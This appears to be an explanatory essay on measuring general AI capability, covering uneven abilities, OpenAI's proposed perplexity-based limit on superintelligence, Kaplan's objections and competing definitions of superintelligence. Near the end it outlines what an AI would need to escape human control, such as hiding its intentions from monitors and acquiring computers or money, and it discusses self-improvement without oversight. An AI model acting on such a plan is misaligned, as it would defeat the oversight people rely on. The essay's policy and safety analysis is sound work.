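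The table partly supports this, since the even system finishes the five-step project twice as often as the uneven one with the same average skill. But unevenness protects people only when it leaves a system weak at a necessary step. In the earlier invented example, Systems A and C were equally uneven, but C's worst ability was as good as A's best. If three standard deviations above the human average were enough for every step of a plan, C could carry it out alone despite its unevenness.

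The suggestion also applies only to systems acting alone. A person who wants to cause harm will supply the abilities a system lacks, so unevenness does much less to prevent misuse. Relying on people makes a system safer only if they understand enough to object, and an AI system could get help from people who don't know the purpose of their work, or from another AI system with different strengths.

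Gaps in a system's abilities can also create dangers. Morris and colleagues describe a system that is superhuman in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to operate safely. It might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the consequences and cause a serious accident while still under human control. They offer no data on how often unevenness would prevent harm or cause it, and they call for research on how measures of jaggedness relate to real risks.

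## Defining and limiting superintelligence with one number

Some AI developers now want to limit AI's general capabilities as well as guard against particular dangers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, posted on 30 November 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that developers agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, but a developer would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each limit.

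Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that OpenAI suggests measuring progress towards a limit with perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. OpenAI calls perplexity its "closest approximation of model IQ" and says the first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. The post doesn't give a value for that limit or say who would check that developers obey it.

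Downes (2026), in the commentary *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That seems too harsh, because a developer could fail the monitoring condition. But until someone puts a number on the limit, nobody can tell whether it would stop any particular model. It is also unclear whether any single number could set the limit for systems with capabilities as uneven as today's.

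### How perplexity works

A language model reads a text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. If it gives high probabilities to the tokens that really do come next, its perplexity is low:

perplexity = (1 ÷ product of the probabilities it gave to the actual tokens)^(1 ÷ number of tokens)

For example, suppose a model gave the four tokens of a text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is the fourth root of 1 ÷ 0.01, or 3.16. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among about three equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which they call the loss and which is 1.15 here. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1 and a loss of 0.

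OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed the measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), a week before Altman and Brockman's post. He argues that most AI techniques use the intelligence that comes from training a model to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge amount of data. Prediction and compression are equivalent because a good predictor can give short codes to the tokens it expects. A token with a probability of 0.5 needs one bit, one with a probability of 0.25 needs two, and the whole four-token text needs about 6.6. A model has to learn something about mathematics or programming to predict the next line of a proof or a program, so a single score can reflect many abilities.

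The score comes from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes later and doesn't affect the score.

OpenAI tests its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), the loss on this code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once it reached about 0.76. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct token therefore rose from about 37% to 47%. Over a passage of 100 tokens, the later model gives the correct text a probability about ten billion times higher, but neither comparison measures how much more capable the model is.

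*General capability* (Lewis, 2026), an essay on AI's lack of a good unit of measurement, compares loss to reaction time in people. Faster reactions tend to go with higher intelligence, but equal gains in speed don't mean equal gains in intelligence. Unequal steps wouldn't matter for a limit on loss if researchers knew in advance which abilities appeared at which value, but they learned this only afterwards. When OpenAI published its graph, Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would fall where on it.

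The proposal also aims to limit AI relative to people, but perplexity doesn't compare a model's performance with theirs. Someone would have to translate a loss of, say, 0.7 into a lead over people, and that lead would vary by ability.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but he objected to basing a limit on it. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) gives the fullest summary of his objections.

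The first is that loss misses whatever a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared the losses of four OpenAI models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | Roughly the same | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower | 137 |

A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. When the public index began, Epoch AI estimated that a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's task time horizon. If Anthropic's points are similar in size, the gap equals about four doublings, none of which appear in the loss.

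Epoch AI's public index supports Kaplan's figures. It scores o1 at 142.7 and o3 at 147.1. This check isn't fully independent, because Anthropic built its index using Epoch AI's method and much of Epoch AI's data, then added its own benchmarks.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily game the measure by changing how they train a model so that its loss got worse but the finished model was no weaker. For instance, if the loss were measured on code, a developer might be able to move some of the code from pretraining to a later stage. A model that should have been over the limit would then appear to be under it.

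His third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement-learning environments (the tasks and scoring rules a model practises on) and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. If Kaplan is right, the limit could make models more dangerous at any given level of ability. It could also make them more uneven, since reinforcement learning works best on skills a computer can check.

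### How much would a limit on loss slow progress?

OpenAI's own graph strongly supports the first objection. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. During that time, models learned to reason at length and to work as agents. A regulator who watched only the loss would have concluded that models had barely improved.

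In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress a limit of this kind would miss. He studied open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. When the perplexity of the underlying pretrained model was held fixed, their scores on the Epoch index rose 52% as fast over time as those of the best open models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). The result was much the same whether he calculated perplexity on code, web pages or a mixture.

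A limit would therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if the result also holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov isn't sure of. The effect could well be smaller, because his models came from a period without a limit, and developers who had reached one would put more effort into everything else. The best models have gained about 14 points a year on the public index since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason at length. Even if a limit halved that speed, the most Ivanov thinks possible, the best models would still gain about 7 points a year, slightly more than models that don't reason at length.

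Losses are hard to compare between developers, because each tests its models on its own private code, and some code is easier to predict. Models also divide text into tokens differently. If another model divided the four-token text into two longer tokens and gave the whole text the same probability of 0.01, its perplexity would be 10 instead of 3.16, and its loss per token would be twice as high. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this. Correcting for differences in the code would require a shared test text, which would be harder to arrange because every developer would have to keep it out of training.

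Changes of this kind could distort even one company's graph. OpenAI adopted a new way of dividing text into tokens with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the graph may not correct for it. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

Loss still has advantages over the alternatives. It has no practical ceiling yet, whereas many benchmarks have become too easy. It also reflects improvements in training methods, which a limit on computation does not account for. Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Pretraining has also started to improve quickly again, so loss may be a better guide to the next few models than it was to the last few. Mowshowitz sees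 a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 on OpenAI's graph.

Kaplan would keep loss and add three other measures: a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. These measures relate more directly to the dangers that worry him, but some will be hard to apply. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan also raises the idea of placing outside evaluators inside the companies, which neither OpenAI post mentions.

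A limit could also apply to what developers do instead of what their models can do. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) would restrict the computation that companies spend on making AI more capable. This limit would cover reinforcement learning and wouldn't require a unit of intelligence. But someone would have to decide which work to restrict, and companies would have a reason to relabel their projects as safety research. Westover and Sheffield prefer a definition that covers too much work to one that covers too little.

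### What "general superintelligence" could mean

Even if everyone agreed on how to test models, they would still have to decide which combination of abilities counts as superintelligence. The usual definitions differ mainly in how many weaknesses they allow.

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", which allows no exceptions. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". His definition allows a few weaknesses, and it also allows some domains to be excluded as being of no interest. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) quotes both definitions, along with Google DeepMind's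 looser standard for artificial general intelligence, a system at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks.

Morris and colleagues' idea of a floor suggests a stricter test. If the floor is literally the lowest score in a system's profile, the system would be generally superhuman only if its weakest ability were superhuman.

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) uses a total score instead. It divides human cognition into ten broad domains, such as mathematics, working memory and visual processing, and gives each a weight of 10%. A score of 100% means the system matches a well-educated adult in all ten. No domain can contribute more than 10%, so exceptional mathematical ability can't make up for a poor memory. But a system could still score 90% with no ability in one domain.

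An invented system shows how much the choice matters. Its scores are in standard deviations above the human average:

| Domain | Score |
|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9 |
| Programming | 8 |
| Factual knowledge | 7 |
| Biology | 5 |
| Law | 5 |
| Writing | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3 |
| Planning | 3 |
| Visual reasoning | 1 |
| Learning on the job | −2 |

If "superhuman" means at least three standard deviations above the human average, different rules give different verdicts:

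| Rule | Result | Generally superhuman? |
|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 3 | 4.3 | Yes |
| At least eight domains at 3 or above | 8 | Yes |
| At least nine domains at 3 or above | 8 | No |
| Lowest score of at least 3 | −2 | No |

Both middle rules are reasonable readings of "virtually all". A capped total like that of Hendrycks and colleagues gives an even stranger result. If a score of 1 earns full marks in a domain, the system gets full marks in nine domains but not in the tenth, so it would fall short of human-level AI on the capped total while counting as generally superhuman on the plain average.

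The list of domains also affects the result. If we split learning on the job into three domains (say, remembering earlier work, responding to correction and picking up new tools) and the system scored −2 on each, its average would fall from 4.3 to 3.25 and its share of superhuman domains from 80% to 67%, even though its abilities hadn't changed. The lowest score would still be −2, but adding domains can only lower the minimum or leave it unchanged, so practically any system will have a weakness if the list is long enough.

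#### A definition is not a limit

The stricter the definition of superintelligence, the more systems a ban on it would allow. Suppose governments banned any system whose lowest score was 3 or more. A developer could raise the invented system's programming score from 8 to 50 without breaking the rule, as long as it didn't improve visual reasoning. The rule would allow extremely high scores in individual skills, which are often the source of the danger.

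A limit on the average would catch some of those peaks, but a developer could offset them by lowering other scores. If the limit were 4, lowering the invented system's law score from 5 to 1 would bring its average down to 3.9. The system would be just as good at programming, so its hacking would probably be just as dangerous. Kaplan's second objection to perplexity is similar, since a developer could worsen a model's perplexity without removing the abilities that matter.

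### The argument against a single scale

Chilson and Schwitzgebel, philosophers at the University of California, Riverside, think there is no correct rule. They reject the common picture in which AI advances along a single scale from narrow systems to human-level ones and then to superintelligence.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel define a system as more generally intelligent the more kinds of goals it can use information to achieve, and the more kinds of environments it can do this in. There are many possible goals and environments, and a system can do well with some and badly with others. To measure general intelligence with one number, we would have to divide the goals and environments into types and decide how much each type counts. They argue that no division or weighting is uniquely correct. If one model of intelligence gives a system a level of 3.56, another that is about as plausible will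 give it a very different level.

Using people as the standard for intelligence will favour systems like people, because the test will be based on what people do well. People are good at vision and language but bad at remembering long lists or doing sums in their heads. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that we can't detect electrical fields in water or talk to dolphins by echolocation. We don't conclude from this that we lack general intelligence.

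Two rules for interpreting tests follow from their argument.

An odd failure doesn't, on its own, disprove great ability. Researchers can change a picture so slightly that people notice nothing, yet an image-recognition program mislabels it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that the programs were responding consistently to real features of the images that people can't see. This counts against critics who took the errors as proof that such programs understand nothing. People also have blind spots, such as optical illusions, which might look ridiculous to a mind that didn't share them. Similarly, Go programs that lose to a simple trick still beat every champion in normal play.

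The second rule is that one excellent score doesn't prove broad ability. A person who does well on an IQ test will probably be good at many other things, because abilities correlate among people, but a language model can get the same score without having those other abilities.

I think the first rule is right, as long as we take "on its own" seriously. A failure is still evidence about the task where it happened. If a system keeps losing track of long projects, that is strong evidence about whether it could run a company, though weak evidence about its mathematical ability.

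The second rule needs a similar qualification, because language models' scores on different benchmarks correlate strongly. One good result is therefore decent evidence that a model will also beat other language models on other benchmarks. It is much weaker evidence about how the model compares with people, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that one score can't show a human-like range of abilities.

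### When one number is good enough

A scale can be useful without being uniquely correct. Lewis doubts that anyone can measure the size of a gain in AI capability, but he accepts that a single number summarises human intelligence fairly well and predicts school results, job performance and fatal accidents. He thinks much the same is true of benchmark scores for AI models. Epoch AI designed its index to work like an IQ test, as a summary of ability that is useful across many tasks.

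The choice of weights also matters less as one system's lead over another grows. A system that beats another in every domain has the higher average under any weights that aren't negative. Different weights can rank the two systems differently only if each is better in at least one domain.

The invented profile has one score below the human average, for learning on the job. The other nine scores average 5. If we give learning on the job a weight of w and share the rest equally among the other nine, then:

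overall score = 5 × (1 − w) − 2 × w = 5 − 7w

The score falls below zero, the human average, only if w is more than 5 ÷ 7, or about 71%. Few people would think that learning on the job makes up that much of intelligence, so nearly everyone should agree that this system is more capable overall than an average person. But the score falls below 3 if w is more than 2 ÷ 7, or about 29%, and someone who considers learning central to intelligence could easily choose a weight that high. People who agree that the system beats the average person could therefore still disagree about whether it is generally superhuman, because they give learning different weights.

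If every score rose by another five standard deviations, the lowest would be 3, so both claims would hold under any weights, even though the system would be as uneven as before. Chilson and Schwitzgebel's argument is therefore strongest for systems like today's, which are better than people at some things and worse at others. It would matter much less in practice for a system that was better at everything people care about.

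They doubt that we will see such a system, because they expect people to remain better at some things as long as AI differs from us in its basic design. That is possible, but a difference in design doesn't guarantee it. Calculators work nothing like a human brain, and people have no advantage over them at long division. A different design is a good reason to expect AI to have an unusual pattern of strengths, but a much weaker reason to expect its weakest abilities to stay below ours.

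An average is also a poor guide to weak-link tasks, where a single score of −2 could ruin a project whatever weights we choose. And a number that predicts well today can stop doing so when developers change their methods. Loss was a good guide to ability when models gained most of their ability from pretraining, but reinforcement learning then raised the scores of GPT-4o's successors by 15 to 22 points without changing loss much.

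### Dangerous without being superhuman at everything

Good's definition of an ultraintelligent machine requires it to surpass people at every intellectual activity, but his argument for an "intelligence explosion" depends only on its ability to design machines. He reasoned that since designing machines is an intellectual activity, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better ones, which would set off the explosion. A machine that was superhuman at designing AI but mediocre at law, poetry and picture puzzles could set one off just as well. It might then design a successor without those weaknesses.

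Kaplan is most concerned about this kind of self-improvement without human oversight, so he wants to track how much AI speeds up AI research. As AI took over more of that research, oversight would depend more on whether people understood what it was doing.

A system would need different abilities to escape human control. It would have to hide its intentions from the people and programs monitoring it, get access to computers or money, and stick to a plan long enough to carry it out. The invented system's poor visual reasoning would hardly hinder it, but its inability to learn on the job might hinder it a lot, unless good notes or help from other AI systems could make up for it.

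One strong ability, such as hacking, can be enough for misuse, because the person misusing the system can supply some of the skills it lacks.

A system could also transform the economy without being superhuman in any domain, because developers can copy it and it doesn't need to sleep. Ten thousand copies of a system only as good as an ordinary engineer, each working 168 hours a week instead of 40, would do as much work as 42,000 engineers if the work could be divided up. The system's scores would still all be unremarkable. Bostrom allows for this to some extent by distinguishing parity with one person from parity with the combined abilities of all humanity, but a benchmark that compares one model with one person can't show which of these a system has reached.

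Chilson and Schwitzgebel pass on a related warning from the philosopher Susan Schneider, who calls AI systems that mix superhuman skills with serious deficits "savant systems". Such a system can be more capable than people in important ways without ever resembling them, so people who expect AI to become human-like before it becomes superhuman may be caught off guard.

OpenAI's condition for the first limit, that people can still monitor what models do, fits these dangers better than its yardstick does. Whether monitoring works depends on how well a model can hide things and how good the monitors are, and either can change while the model's perplexity stays the same. A developer could test monitoring directly by instructing a model to carry out a hidden task and counting how often the monitors notice.

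Loss could still be useful as an early trigger for testing. Developers know a model's loss before reinforcement learning begins, so a rule could require them to test the model for dangerous abilities before training it further if the loss has dropped unusually far. Because o1 and o3 improved so much at nearly constant loss, developers would also have to repeat the tests during reinforcement learning, even if the loss had barely changed.
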